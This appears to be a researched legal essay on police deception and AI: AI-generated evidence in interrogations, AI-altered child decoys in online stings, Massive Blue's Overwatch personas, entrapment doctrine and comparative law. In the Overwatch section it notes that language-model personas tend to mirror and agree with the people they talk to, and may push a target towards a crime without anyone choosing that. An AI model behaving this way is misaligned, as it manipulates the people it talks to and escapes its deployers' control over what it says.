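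HB 2596, which Representative Curtis Tarver introduced in February 2025, would extend the Illinois presumption to adults accused of felonies and some sexual misdemeanours. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 2596* (2025), the bill has twice gone to the House criminal law committee and twice returned to the Rules Committee, most recently on 27 March 2026, with no recorded vote. Similar bills failed earlier in other states. A 2014 Connecticut bill would have created a presumption against confessions obtained with false evidence, but state prosecutors persuaded lawmakers to leave the matter to the courts. A New York bill introduced in 2021 would have treated confessions as involuntary when police knowingly gave false facts about the evidence.

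Virginia's seems to be the only enacted American statute on interrogation that names AI. Laws elsewhere still protect many suspects from AI-generated evidence. Illinois, for example, restricts communicating false facts about evidence to minors under interrogation, which plainly covers playing them a fake video. Texas law may also protect adults. In *Wilson v. State* (2010), a detective had altered a laboratory report to falsely show the suspect's fingerprints on a pistol magazine. The state's highest criminal court excluded the confession because the detective had broken the criminal law against fabricating evidence, and Texas courts may not use evidence that officers obtain by breaking the law. The offence covers any false "record, document, or thing" that someone uses to affect an investigation. A deepfake video would probably qualify, and the defendant would not need to prove that it overbore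 his will.

California has added two narrower protections. AB 572 (2025), now section 7287 of its Government Code, bars officers and prosecutors from using threats or deception, including "fabricated evidence" (quoted from Counsel Stack's copy of the text), when they interview the immediate family of someone whom police have killed or seriously injured. By 1 January 2027, agencies must also have a policy requiring officers to tell the family, before a formal interview, whether their relative is dead or injured, if the officers know. The section has no rule excluding statements obtained in breach of it.

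California's other law, AB 1905, restricts undercover questioning in custody. The state already barred officers from deceiving minors during interrogations, but a supposed fellow prisoner working for the police could still question young suspects. The law forbids officers and their agents to seek statements undercover from a prisoner under 26 about a crime committed before he turned 18, except to avert an imminent threat to life. A court must consider a breach when deciding whether to admit the statement but need not exclude it, and a wilful breach counts against the officer's credibility. According to CalMatters' *AB 1905* (2026), the governor signed the law on 27 September 2026, and its evidence rules apply to statements obtained from 1 January 2027. Sheriffs and the Los Angeles County district attorney's office opposed it.

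Supporters of AB 1905 cited *People v. Zapata* (2026), in which undercover agents questioned an adult in a holding cell after police had falsely told him that a witness had identified him. An appeal court reversed his conviction. The law does not mention software, but an officer who used a chatbot to pose as a young prisoner's friend would presumably count as working undercover.

### Germany, England and the Méndez Principles

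Section 136a of Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure protects a suspect's freedom to decide whether and how to answer. It bars officials from impairing that freedom through ill-treatment, exhaustion, drugs, hypnosis or deception (*Täuschung*), among other means. Courts may not use a statement obtained by these means, even if the suspect consents. The ban on deception would cover an interrogation deepfake even though the section doesn't mention AI, and it would also cover the lie in *Frazier*.

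German courts interpret deception fairly narrowly, however. Officers may withhold what they know or ask trick questions, but they may not invent evidence. In 1988 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against an officer who had falsely told a suspect that the evidence was overwhelming. The provision also applies mainly to open questioning. In 1996 the same court allowed evidence, in serious cases, from a phone call in which an acquaintance had got a suspect to talk at the police's request while someone listened in. Courts may also admit evidence that officers find as a result of a forbidden interrogation. After an officer threatened the kidnapper Magnus Gäfgen with pain in 2002, the trial court excluded his statements to the police but admitted the evidence they led to, including the body of the child he had killed.

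England relies on judges' discretion. Under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court may exclude prosecution evidence that would have "such an adverse effect on the fairness of the proceedings" that the court ought not to admit it. In *R v Mason* (1988), police had no real evidence against a man suspected of setting fire to a car. They told him and his solicitor that his fingerprint was on glass from the bottle used in the attack. The solicitor advised him to explain himself, and he confessed. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and said it hoped never to hear of such deceit again. It gave particular weight to the lie told to the solicitor, so *Mason* doesn't quite require courts to exclude every confession obtained by lying about evidence. In *R v Bailey and Smith* (1993), the court accepted a trick in which officers pretended to be reluctant to put two suspects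 in the same cell, which they had bugged.

Since 1992, police in England and Wales have trained in PEACE, a method in which interviewers seek a full account and then test it against the evidence rather than press for a confession. In 2021, international experts led by Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, published the Méndez Principles, which recommend a similar approach worldwide and reject coercive and manipulative questioning. The principles do not bind any state, and no one appears to have measured their effect on convictions or false confessions.

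England offers some evidence on Magid's claim that police need deception to solve cases. Studies of English police stations have commonly found that about half or more of suspects confess, and the rate did not collapse when officers gave up manipulative tactics. But England also introduced recording and free legal advice in police stations around the same time, and since 1994 courts have been able to draw conclusions from a suspect's silence, which gives suspects a reason to talk that Americans don't have. A review by Christian Meissner and colleagues found that, in laboratory experiments, questioning aimed at gathering information produced more true confessions and fewer false ones than direct questioning, while accusatory questioning produced more of both. Because those experiments compared whole styles of interview, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from giving up lies about evidence.

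## AI-generated children as decoys in online stings

The proposed bans on AI in interrogation rooms would not apply to undercover work, where American police already use AI-generated pictures. Officers have posed online as children for decades, mostly through text. If a target asks for a photograph, a picture of the officer would show an adult, and a picture of a real child would exploit that child. With AI, police can invent a child's face or make an officer look fourteen.

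### New Mexico's test of Snapchat

In 2024, investigators at the New Mexico Department of Justice opened a Snapchat account for a fictional 14-year-old girl under the name "Sexy14Heather". CapEdge, drawing on a Washington Post report, describes the pictures of her as AI-generated. The state then used what happened to the account as evidence against Snap, which runs the app.

The New Mexico Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Amended Complaint for Abatement and Civil Penalties* gives the state's version. The account first listed Heather as 18, and investigators then changed her age to 14. Snapchat made the account private but still recommended it to other users. When Heather searched for 15-year-olds, the app's suggestions included an account describing itself as "sugar baby 4 pay". Within a day, according to the complaint, a user called Enzo added her as a friend, and the app then suggested more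 than 91 other users, many of them adults who posted or wanted sexually explicit material. Snapchat blocked some of her searches for abuse images, but when she searched for "teen" it recommended accounts with names such as "addfortrading". It kept sending her notifications after she stopped searching.

Some of the recommended users wrote to her. One called himself, in his user name, a single father over fifty looking for someone younger. After learning her age and receiving a photograph, he sent one of himself. Another's first message was a picture of his penis.

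The AI-generated face probably mattered most in these private exchanges. According to the complaint, the recommendations resulted from Heather's searches and her link to Enzo. Her username alone would have attracted people seeking to exploit children.

New Mexico sued Snap in September 2024 after a months-long investigation. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation also found more than 10,000 records from the previous year relating to Snap and child sexual abuse material. The state argues that Snap broke the state's consumer protection law by overstating the app's safety to the public, and that the app's design is a public nuisance. According to Tech Policy Press, the state wants up to $5,000 per violation and a permanent injunction.

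In its motion to dismiss, Snap (2024) attacked the state's investigation. It said that the state's "operatives" had searched for Enzo and added him, not the other way round, and that they had sent friend requests from Heather's account to users with names like "nudedude_22". Snap also argued that New Mexico courts had no jurisdiction over it, that the First Amendment bars the age checks and warnings the state wants, and that it is protected by Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The state says in its complaint that it is suing over Snap's own design choices and public statements.

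The complaint partly supports Snap's factual objection. It stresses that Heather had added nobody when Enzo found her, but a few paragraphs later it describes her adding the user who sent the explicit picture. If Snap is also right about Enzo, the test shows what the app offers an account that searches recklessly, but it shows much less about what a child who only signs up would see. The result would still be useful, since real 14-year-olds search recklessly too. A screen recording of the whole session would settle who added whom.

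Besides the evidence from Heather, the state's complaint quotes internal messages from 2022 in which Snap staff discussed about 10,000 user reports a month of sextortion, meaning blackmail over sexual images. Snap's records might prove how common such abuse is, which evidence from an invented girl cannot do.

In April 2025 a judge refused to dismiss New Mexico's case against Snap (Legal Newsline, *Attorney General Raúl Torrez Secures Major Legal Victory Against Snap Inc*, 2025). Lee's *Social media company accused of easing exploitation* reports that the case then moved to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. No news of a trial, verdict or settlement had appeared by early December 2026. Snap agreed in November to settle a Los Angeles case, but that was a private suit by two teenagers, to which New Mexico was not a party (Claims Journal, *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA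 Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2026).

The same attorney general has already won a similar case against Meta, which owns Instagram. CBS News reports that that case also relied on agents who opened accounts posing as children. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a jury trial that ended in March 2026 and a trial before a judge in May. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and in August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million to repair the harm. Meta said it would appeal.

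Biedscheid also held that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering Meta to change its algorithm. Much of the evidence from Heather's account concerns an algorithm's recommendations. New Mexico could therefore win money from Snap without getting the change the decoy was meant to justify.

### The Hartford advertisement

*Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026), from The Advocate, a Connecticut newspaper, reports that police in Hartford used AI to make a detective look younger in three photographs. They posted the pictures in an advertisement listing sexual acts for sale, on a website suspected of promoting prostitution, including of minors. Three men replied. According to the police, the detective made clear by text that the girl in the advertisement was 15, and the men still arranged to meet her at a hotel, where officers arrested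 them. The men, aged 34, 56 and 85, face charges of attempted sexual assault and related attempts. These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on the use of the pictures.

Hartford police say they have used such software for about two years. In nearby Bloomfield, an officer sent an AI-altered picture to a 24-year-old man who had allegedly asked for photographs after hearing that the girl was 14, and he was also arrested and charged. In California, an officer made himself look like a 13-year-old boy as early as January 2022, in an investigation of an elementary school teacher.

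One prosecution has gone through a full trial. A police officer in Snyder, Texas, used age-regression software to pose as a 13-year-old girl, and a 38-year-old man came to meet her in a park with whiskey, Skittles and a towel. He was convicted and sentenced to ten years in prison. The verdict shows that a prosecution can succeed when police use an altered picture, but the items he brought would have been damaging evidence whatever picture, if any, the officer had used.

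Mike Lawlor, a criminal justice professor and former prosecutor, told The Advocate that the Connecticut tactic is not entrapment as long as the target was already disposed to commit the crime. He compared it to an officer who stands on a street corner and waits for drivers to ask for drugs. The comparison fits the Hartford advertisement fairly well, but it would not fit every sting police could run with the same software. An AI-generated decoy could pursue a target for months or change its appearance to please him, which the officer in Lawlor's comparison does not do.

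### Twenty-six months of letters

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with that kind of pursuit in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had legally ordered two magazines of photographs of nude boys in February 1984, three months before Congress changed the law. Postal inspectors found his name on the bookseller's mailing list, and from January 1985 two government agencies wrote to him as five invented organisations and a pen pal. Some of the organisations claimed to campaign for sexual freedom and sent him questionnaires about his tastes. The pen pal professed whatever interests Jacobson seemed to have, a technique the inspector called "mirroring". Jacobson wrote back twice and then stopped.

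In 1987, after 26 months of this, he ordered a magazine showing boys in sexual acts from a catalogue the government had sent him. Agents arrested him when it arrived, searched his house, and found no other sexual material involving children except his two old magazines and what the government had mailed him.

The Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four, because prosecutors had not shown that he was disposed to commit the crime before the government first wrote to him. His order in 1987 proved only that he was willing by then, and the government's letters might have made him so. His lawful purchase in 1984 showed an interest in such pictures but not a readiness to break the law for them. Justice White added that the defence would probably have failed if agents had simply offered the material and Jacobson had "promptly availed himself of this criminal opportunity". Justice O'Connor,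 dissenting, thought the government should only have to prove his disposition when it suggested a crime. She pointed out that agents had offered him illegal material twice and he had ordered it both times.

An entrapment defense under *Jacobson* is weakest when the decoy waits for the target to make contact. The police post a profile or an advertisement, the target responds, and the decoy states her age. If he promptly arranges to meet her, the government has offered an opportunity and he has taken it. Axios' *Number of child predator cases stuns investigators* (2026) describes a sting of this kind in Douglas County, Colorado, where investigators posing as 14-year-old girls posted advertisements in April 2026. They received hundreds of responses and opened ten criminal cases in two days. Most people who responded did not become defendants within those two days, whether because they backed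 out or because the police had no time to pursue them.

Police who wait for a suspect to make contact can still entrap him later in the conversation. In *United States v. Poehlman* (2000), a lonely man looking for a relationship answered an online advertisement from a federal agent posing as a mother. Over months of messages, the agent kept steering him towards the sexual "education" of the supposed mother's children, and a federal appeals court held that he had been entrapped. The Hartford advertisement carries a smaller risk of this kind, because a man looking for an adult prostitute might answer it. His response to the detective's text about her age is therefore much better evidence than his first message.

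A decoy may also lawfully write first. A federal agent made the first call to Duke Lewis in the marijuana case, and *Jacobson* does not require police to suspect a person before they contact him. But because everything the target then does follows the government's approach, prosecutors must rely on how quickly he agreed, or on evidence from before the first message, such as earlier chats with other children. If he answers "you're too young for me" and the decoy keeps writing every week, each new message makes his eventual agreement look more like the government's work. The simplest safeguard is to stop after a refusal, and police who let software write to strangers would need to make sure it stops too.

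The hardest case is a decoy whose pictures the police adjust to the target. An officer with an image generator could notice that a man shows more interest in red-haired girls, or loses interest when the girl looks too young, and send a new picture to match. The analysis under *Jacobson* would depend on the order of events. If the man had agreed to meet a girl he believed was 14 before the officer changed anything, the later pictures would hardly matter. If he had hesitated and then agreed after the fourth picture, the prosecution would have to explain why he had not agreed after the first three. In California, where courts use the objective test, the question would be whether the pictures were likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to commit the crime.

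Making a decoy look older may be a worse tactic than making her look more attractive. A supposed 14-year-old with the face of a 22-year-old attracts men who want adults and gives them a reason to say they never believed her age. Police would get fewer replies but stronger cases if the picture plainly looked like the age they claimed. They should also choose the picture before the conversation starts and keep using it throughout.

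### What a synthetic picture spares

Police have harmed people by using their photographs. In 2010 a U.S. drug enforcement agent set up a Facebook profile in the name of a New York woman, Sondra Arquiett, without her knowledge. He used pictures from her seized phone, including some of her young son and niece. In 2015 the government paid $134,000 to settle her lawsuit. An invented face would have spared her and the children, and it also cannot lead a suspect to an officer's home. Hartford got only part of this second benefit because it started with photographs of a serving detective.

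Police can also run these stings without a picture. In an earlier Hartford sting, reported by FOX61, officers posed online as the aunt of a 15-year-old girl and sold access to her. A detective then played the girl at the hotel. But targets who expect photographs may grow suspicious without one, and an AI-generated picture lets a detective build a persona without putting any child at risk.

AI-generated decoys may still involve real children, because image generators are trained on photographs of them. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse among the links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. Such datasets also include ordinary family photographs. A police picture of a clothed teenager does not reproduce any of these images, and generating it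 does not change the model. Still, a department that justifies the tactic on the grounds that it uses no child's image should be able to name its software and say what its developer trained it on. Age-regression tools that only reshape an officer's face raise the same question, because they are also trained on young faces.

The objection to sexualised pictures is stronger. Before AI, an officer had no lawful way to meet a target's demand for a nude photograph of the girl. An image generator could now produce one. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children. However, a later federal statute criminalises obscene images of invented minors, and many states have passed their own laws on AI-made abuse images. Police who sent such a picture would add abuse material to the network they were investigating,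 and they could not get it back. The picture would also be a much stronger inducement than an ordinary snapshot. In Germany, a specific statute lets investigators use artificial abuse images. American police have no comparable federal authorisation, and nothing in the Hartford or Texas cases suggests they needed it.

Hartford's pictures were a milder case, but police published them next to a price list of sexual acts, and other users of the site could have copied them. Judge Scheb's worry about stray forged reports applies here too, except that a stray copy would advertise a child for sex and would be in strangers' hands rather than official files.

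Disclosure is easier in a sting than in an interrogation, at least if there is a trial. Federal rules require prosecutors to let a defendant inspect photographs that are material to his defence, if he asks. In Hartford, the police report said that the images were "age-reduced". To test a claim of entrapment, a defence lawyer also needs the original photograph, the instructions given to the software, and every version the target received, with the time each was sent. Police should keep the rejected versions as well, because they may show whether an officer was trying to make the girl look 14 or to entice the target.

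Felipe Rodriguez, a retired New York detective, told The Advocate that a defence lawyer could tell jurors that the "picture isn't even real". By itself this is a poor defence, because an attempt charge depends on what the defendant believed and intended, not on whether the girl existed. The same was true of stings in which officers posed as children using only text.

A better defence is that the defendant recognised the picture as AI-made and assumed he was playing out a fantasy with another adult. This is sometimes believable, since people do recognise some AI-made pictures. But a man who spots a fake picture may still believe the sender is a child, since teenagers alter their pictures too. His messages and conduct will usually show what he thought. Someone who asks when the girl's parents will be out, or brings sweets to a park, is behaving as if she were real. The Hartford police were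 right to state the girl's age in words, because their case would then survive even if a juror found the pictures unconvincing.

### When the decoy belongs to a private citizen

In May 2026 a French streamer, not the police, used AI to look and sound like a young girl. The OECD's *AI-Generated Minor Persona Used to Expose Suspected Pedophile in France*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says that he drew a 66-year-old former sports teacher into explicit conversations and broadcast them. The authorities detained the man and are investigating him for making sexual propositions to a minor. French law makes it an offence for an adult to proposition someone online who presents himself as under fifteen, so the charge could still stand even though no real child was involved.

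French criminal courts are unusually open to evidence of this kind. The Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, has long held that judges may not reject evidence from a private person merely because that person obtained it unlawfully or unfairly. Judges must let both sides argue about the evidence and then decide how much weight to give it. The position changes if the authorities took part, so a streamer who works alone has more freedom than a French police officer. In 2017 the court's full bench admitted secret recordings made by a representative of the King of Morocco in a blackmail case, because it found that investigators had not taken part in making them.

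Since *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court has held that the constitutional limits on searches bind only the government, and the entrapment defence covers only the government and those acting for it. In England, the Court of Appeal has allowed that a private group's conduct could be bad enough to stop a trial. But in *R v TL* (2018) it reversed a judge who had halted a case built by a group called Predator Hunters, which had used an adult posing as a 14-year-old girl.

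Prosecutors may still refuse to use the evidence from a sting. In 2006 the television programme *To Catch a Predator* ran a sting in Murphy, Texas, with a volunteer group whose members posed as children. One target, a prosecutor, shot himself as police entered his home. The district attorney prosecuted none of the cases, citing gaps in the evidence and problems of jurisdiction.

AI adds a further reason for caution, because a streamer who can fake a girl's face and voice can also fake the suspect's replies, and shocking broadcasts earn him more money. Before relying on his recording, investigators should look for the same conversation on the suspect's phone or in the platform's records. They should also ask whether any officer encouraged the streamer beforehand, because if one did, American courts could treat the streamer as a government agent and apply *Jacobson* to everything his avatar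 said.

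## Overwatch: AI personas that talk to suspects and protesters

In the Hartford sting, AI altered the pictures but a detective wrote the messages. With Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue, software writes the messages too. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, an investigation based mainly on public records, reported in April 2025 that police departments near the Mexican border were paying for Overwatch. Massive Blue markets its AI personas for talking to suspected traffickers and "college protesters".

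### What the records show

Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for Overwatch, using a state grant meant to prevent human trafficking. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site that draws on the original reporting, the county bought round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media and "a virtual task force of up to 50 AI personas" for three types of investigation.

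Company documents describe some of the personas. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* lists Jason, a shy, bilingual 14-year-old boy of Ecuadorian descent, and a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen. She can chat on the encrypted app Signal. Others are an escort, a pimp, a "college protester", a recruiter for protests, and a lonely divorced woman who likes baking and activism.

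The software scans open social media and other sites for potential suspects, then uses AI personas to contact them by text message or on social media. The documents 404 Media obtained do not explain how the software decides who is a potential suspect.

These are mostly sales materials, so they show what the company offered, not how police used it. No public evidence shows that any department used a protest persona on a real protester.

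As of summer 2024, the Pinal County sheriff's office had used Overwatch for about six months without it leading to any arrests, though the office was following a lead in an arson case. Trafficking investigations can take longer than that, so the lack of arrests doesn't prove that Overwatch is useless. When a county supervisor, Kevin Cavanaugh, asked for an explanation at a public meeting, the chief deputy replied that the details were essentially trade secrets and that he didn't want to "tip our hand to the bad guys". Mike McGraw, a co-founder of Massive Blue, told 404 Media that disclosing proprietary information could endanger investigations and victims. The company would not name its police customers or say how many arrests Overwatch had led to.

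Secrecy about which accounts are fake is reasonable, since a known decoy is useless. Hiding the selection of targets from the elected officials who oversee the county's money is much less reasonable. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, asked the county for contracts, policies and presentations. His *Massive Blue (Pinal County)* shows that the county released redacted emails in August and September 2024. He appealed because company presentations and email attachments were missing. The county asked him to identify the missing files and closed the request when, by its account, he did not answer. Koebler's *Massive Blue (Texas Department of Public Safety)* (2024) shows that the state police released some files, asked the attorney general whether they could withhold others, and handed over more after the ruling.

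Yuma County, Arizona, tried Overwatch in 2023 under a $10,000 contract, which it did not renew because the product did not meet the sheriff's needs. Pinal County does not appear to have announced whether it kept its contract. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (August 2026) described Massive Blue as offering its personas to departments across the country. No prosecution built on an Overwatch conversation had become public by early December 2026.

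### Bots behind fake sex advertisements

American police had used chatbots in stings for several years before Overwatch. The best documented of these stings are the National Johns Suppression Initiatives, in which the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, periodically coordinates operations against people who buy sex. In early 2018, according to the Cook County Sheriff's Office's *National Sex Trafficking Sting Nets over 630 Sex Buyers and Pimps/Traffickers* (2018), six municipalities tried a bot called Project Intercept, made by the charity Seattle Against Slavery. It was the first use of such a bot in a national operation.

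The operation with 503 arrests ran from 23 June to 28 July 2019, and Pierga (2019) announced the results for the sheriff on 31 July. More than two dozen agencies took part. In six cities, they posted fake advertisements linked to a bot from the company childsafe.ai that chatted with thousands of would-be buyers. The bot eventually sent each man a warning about the legal and social consequences of buying sex (Cook County Sheriff's Office, *National Sex Buyer Sting Nets More Than 500 Arrests*).

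The bot was therefore meant to scare men off. Officers made the arrests, more than half of which were related to internet advertisements. That category includes older stings without a bot. *Discouraging the Demand That Fosters Sex Trafficking* (Van der Watt, 2023) explains that in these stings an officer answers the buyers himself. The published figures don't show how many of the 503 men, if any, had talked to a bot first.

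The share of arrests that came from advertisements also varied widely between operations that all used bots. The August 2018 row comes from the Cook County Sheriff's Office's *National Sex Buyer Sting Nets More Than 450 Arrests* (2018), and the next row comes from the same office's *National Sex Buyer Sting Nets More Than 390 Arrests*.

| Operation | Sex buyers arrested (at least) | Where the arrests came from |
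|---|---|---|
| July–August 2018 | 473 | Mostly street stings |
| January–February 2019 | 372 | More than two-thirds related to internet advertisements |
| June–July 2019 | 503 | More than half related to internet advertisements |

In the winter operation, bots exchanged nearly 8,500 messages with 1,477 people, or about six messages each. Police arrested one man after 350 texts to the bots' numbers.

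A bot has little opportunity to talk anyone into a crime in a six-message chat that ends in a warning. The men had also answered an advertisement for sex before the bot messaged them. Overwatch's personas, by contrast, can approach people first and are meant to keep them talking.

### What changes when software does the talking

In *Jacobson*, the postal inspector chose to mirror his target's interests and could explain that choice in court. A language model may do the same without anyone choosing it, because these models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Instructions that an engineer in New York wrote months earlier may affect how hard a persona pushes a man in Arizona.

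Courts would almost certainly hold the police responsible for what a persona says. In *Sherman*, where an informer begged a recovering addict for drugs, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let the government escape responsibility by claiming ignorance of its informer's methods. The same reasoning should apply to software the police buy and use. A department would be wise to decide in advance that its personas will never be the first to propose a crime.

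A defendant who pleads entrapment will need the whole conversation, and Criminal Legal News asks whether the logs are tamper-proof and whether detectives can leave messages out. Keeping complete logs is possible. The charity Street Grace runs a decoy chatbot called Gracie, which uses hundreds of invented adolescent personas. According to the charity's *Introducing Transaction Intercept (TI)*, once a man has shown that he means to buy, the bot tells him that police have stored the chat in a permanent file.

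Federal rules already entitle a defendant to see his own recorded statements if he asks. They are less clear about whether he can see the persona's instructions, the model version, and messages that software drafted and an officer rejected, especially if these are on the company's servers. A company may also claim them as trade secrets, but that claim may fail. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant's experts access to the source code of a DNA-matching program, under conditions that protected the owner.

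If police lose the logs, the defendant must usually prove bad faith to show that the loss violated due process under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988). Arizona's own courts help defendants more, because *State v. Willits* (1964) lets jurors infer that evidence the state failed to keep would have hurt its case.

Secrecy about undercover accounts can also lead courts to dismiss a case. In *Commonwealth v. Dilworth* (2024), a man charged after Boston police had followed him on Snapchat asked for the user names and cartoon avatars of their undercover accounts, to show that officers targeted Black users. Prosecutors refused to comply with the judge's order to provide them, and the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the dismissal of his case. Police who use Overwatch conversations at trial will probably face similar requests about their fifty personas.

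Even with a full transcript, the defence could not question the persona about its motives the way Hoffa's lawyers questioned Partin. Software can't testify, and American courts have generally held that the constitutional right to confront witnesses does not extend to machine output. The supervising officer can testify about the settings he chose and what he saw on the screen. To learn more about how the persona worked, the defence would need to question someone from the company.

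Even fairly accurate software would flag many innocent people. Suppose it contacts 10,000 people, ten of whom are traffickers, and flags nine of the ten along with 1% of everyone else. Police would have a list of about 109 people, about 100 of them innocent. An officer with time to read the conversations could clear most of them. A persona posing as a pimp will meet some victims of trafficking, and if it is convincing, it could frighten them away from the police. Liberty Nation also raises the possibility that personas will end up gathering intelligence on other bots.

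### Infiltrating political groups

The constitutional limits on searches give a political group little protection, because under *Hoffa* its members bear the risk that a trusted friend works for the government. Their main protection is the First Amendment, which is hard to enforce. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), activists sued over an Army programme that sent agents to public meetings and kept files on civilians. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they could not sue merely because knowing about the surveillance discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

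In the 1980s, immigration agents secretly recorded services in Arizona churches that sheltered Central American refugees. In *Presbyterian Church v. United States* (1989), a federal appeals court let the churches sue because the surveillance had kept worshippers away. A group that never discovers an AI persona could not show this kind of harm, because its members would have no reason to stay away.

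The same appeals court set a standard for the infiltration itself in *United States v. Mayer* (2007). An FBI agent had joined an association that campaigned against age-of-consent laws, and a member he met there planned a trip abroad to have sex with boys. The court held that such an investigation needs a legitimate law enforcement purpose that outweighs any harm to First Amendment interests. It found that the agent's work met this test because the FBI had reason to believe some members were committing crimes.

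The closest precedent for the "college protester" is *White v. Davis* (1975), a case about Los Angeles police officers who enrolled as students at the University of California, joined student organisations, and filed reports on what people said in class and at meetings. The California Supreme Court held that this would be unconstitutional unless the police could show a compelling reason for it, and sent the case back for trial.

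Some cities have accepted stricter rules to settle lawsuits. In 1978 Memphis agreed in a court decree not to gather intelligence on people's political beliefs and associations. Four decades later its police were using a Facebook account in the name of "Bob Smith" to befriend local activists, and in 2018 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the decree in several ways. New York's police work under the Handschu guidelines, a 1985 settlement that restricts investigations of political activity. Pinal County is not known to be under a comparable decree.

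A man who offers to sell a girl to an "AI pimp" has probably committed a crime by making the offer, but a student who tells a fake classmate that she hates a war and plans to join a march has done nothing unlawful. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), even calling for lawbreaking in general terms is protected unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Software that draws protesters into conversation will therefore collect mostly lawful opinion, even if the targets are called "radicalized", because radical opinions are lawful too.

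Protesters can also be harmed without ever having a trial at which they could object. 404 Media noted that the Trump administration had revoked the visas of hundreds of students, many of whom had protested against Israel's war in Gaza. A foreign student could lose her visa over a remark to a persona, and neither entrapment law nor the rules on excluding evidence were designed for that. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told 404 Media he did not see what problem the protest personas were meant to solve. Criticism has also come from the right, including TheBlaze's *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans*.

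The recruiter persona seems the worst idea on the list. An officer who joins a protest is supposed only to observe it, but a recruiter helps decide who comes and perhaps what they plan. Under a long-standing federal rule, a person can't be guilty of conspiracy if the only other party is a government agent. But a persona that introduces two angry strangers to each other could help create a real conspiracy between them.

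Police may still have good reason to go undercover in a political group, for instance when they have evidence that a member is planning an arson. They should have evidence of a crime, and the persona should talk to the people that evidence implicates. An instruction to find "college protesters" has the software search for people by viewpoint alone.

### Borrowed names and faces

Overwatch's personas are invented, but police have also used real people's identities. In 2010 a drug enforcement agent made a Facebook profile using photographs of Sondra Arquiett, who had been arrested in a drug case. The agent used it to contact at least one wanted man, who would have had reason to blame her if he had discovered that police were behind it. When she sued, the Justice Department first argued that she had implicitly consented by letting agents search her phone. It promised a review after news coverage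 in October 2014, and settled three months later without admitting wrongdoing. The department does not seem to have published any general rule against using a private person's identity.

In 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press employee to find someone who was emailing bomb threats to Timberline High School in Washington state and hiding his location. The agent wrote to the suspect, a fifteen-year-old boy, and asked him to look over a draft article. The boy clicked on a link to photographs, which installed software that revealed his computer's location. He later pleaded guilty.

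The ruse became public only in 2014, and the Associated Press protested that it endangered the credibility of real reporters. The FBI's director, James Comey, said it was lawful and appropriate under the rules of the time. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the agents had not broken FBI policy, which had no specific rule on posing as a journalist when they did it. The FBI had since adopted one, and agents may now pose as journalists only in an approved undercover operation, after review at headquarters and with the consent of the deputy director, who must consult the deputy attorney general.

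That is a sensible way to treat a borrowed identity, since someone senior should weigh the risks when the person whose name the police use can't. But it binds only the FBI, so a county sheriff who bought a persona posing as a student reporter would not need anyone's approval under it. Invented personas can also burden real people. If the Dearborn woman became known as a police bot, strangers might be less willing to trust young Yemeni-American women there.

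Platforms do not distinguish between borrowed and invented names. Facebook's rules forbid fake accounts for everyone, including police. The company wrote to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2014 over Arquiett's profile, to Memphis police in 2018 over "Bob Smith", and to Los Angeles police in 2021. It can delete such accounts, but its rules are terms of service, not law. In *Everett v. State* (2018), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a search warrant based on photographs that a detective saw after befriending a suspect on Facebook with a false profile. American federal law has no equivalent of the EU's general rule that chatbots must disclose that they are machines.

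### Canada's presumption against "Mr. Big" confessions

The most useful judicial limit on friendships that undercover police cultivate with suspects comes from Canada. Nelson Hart's three-year-old twin daughters drowned in a Newfoundland lake in August 2002. Police suspected him but lacked the evidence to charge him. He first said one girl had fallen in and he had left to fetch his wife because he couldn't swim. He later said he had suffered an epileptic seizure.

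In 2005 undercover officers befriended Hart and drew him into an invented criminal organisation. He was poor, had little schooling and rarely left home without his wife. Over four months the officers staged 63 scenes with him, paid him more than $15,000 and took him to good hotels and restaurants. He told them he loved them. He then met the supposed boss, "Mr. Big", who asked about the deaths. Hart repeated the story of the seizure. When the boss told him he was lying, Hart said he had drowned the girls. A jury convicted him of murder.

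Canada's ordinary rules did not protect Hart, because the voluntariness rule covers only confessions to people the suspect believes are in authority, and the right to silence applies only once a suspect is detained. In *R v Hart* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada added a rule for confessions to officers posing as members of a criminal organisation. These are presumed inadmissible unless the prosecution shows that their value as evidence outweighs their prejudicial effect. They are prejudicial because jurors also learn that the accused was eager to join a gang.

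To judge the confession's value, courts first look at the operation, including its length, any money or threats involved, and the suspect's vulnerability. They then look for signs that the confession is true, such as details the public did not know or new evidence that it led to. Separately, a judge may exclude the confession if police abused their power, for example by preying on a mental illness or an addiction. Hart's confessions failed the test of value because they contradicted each other and nothing independent confirmed them. Prosecutors dropped the case, and he went free.

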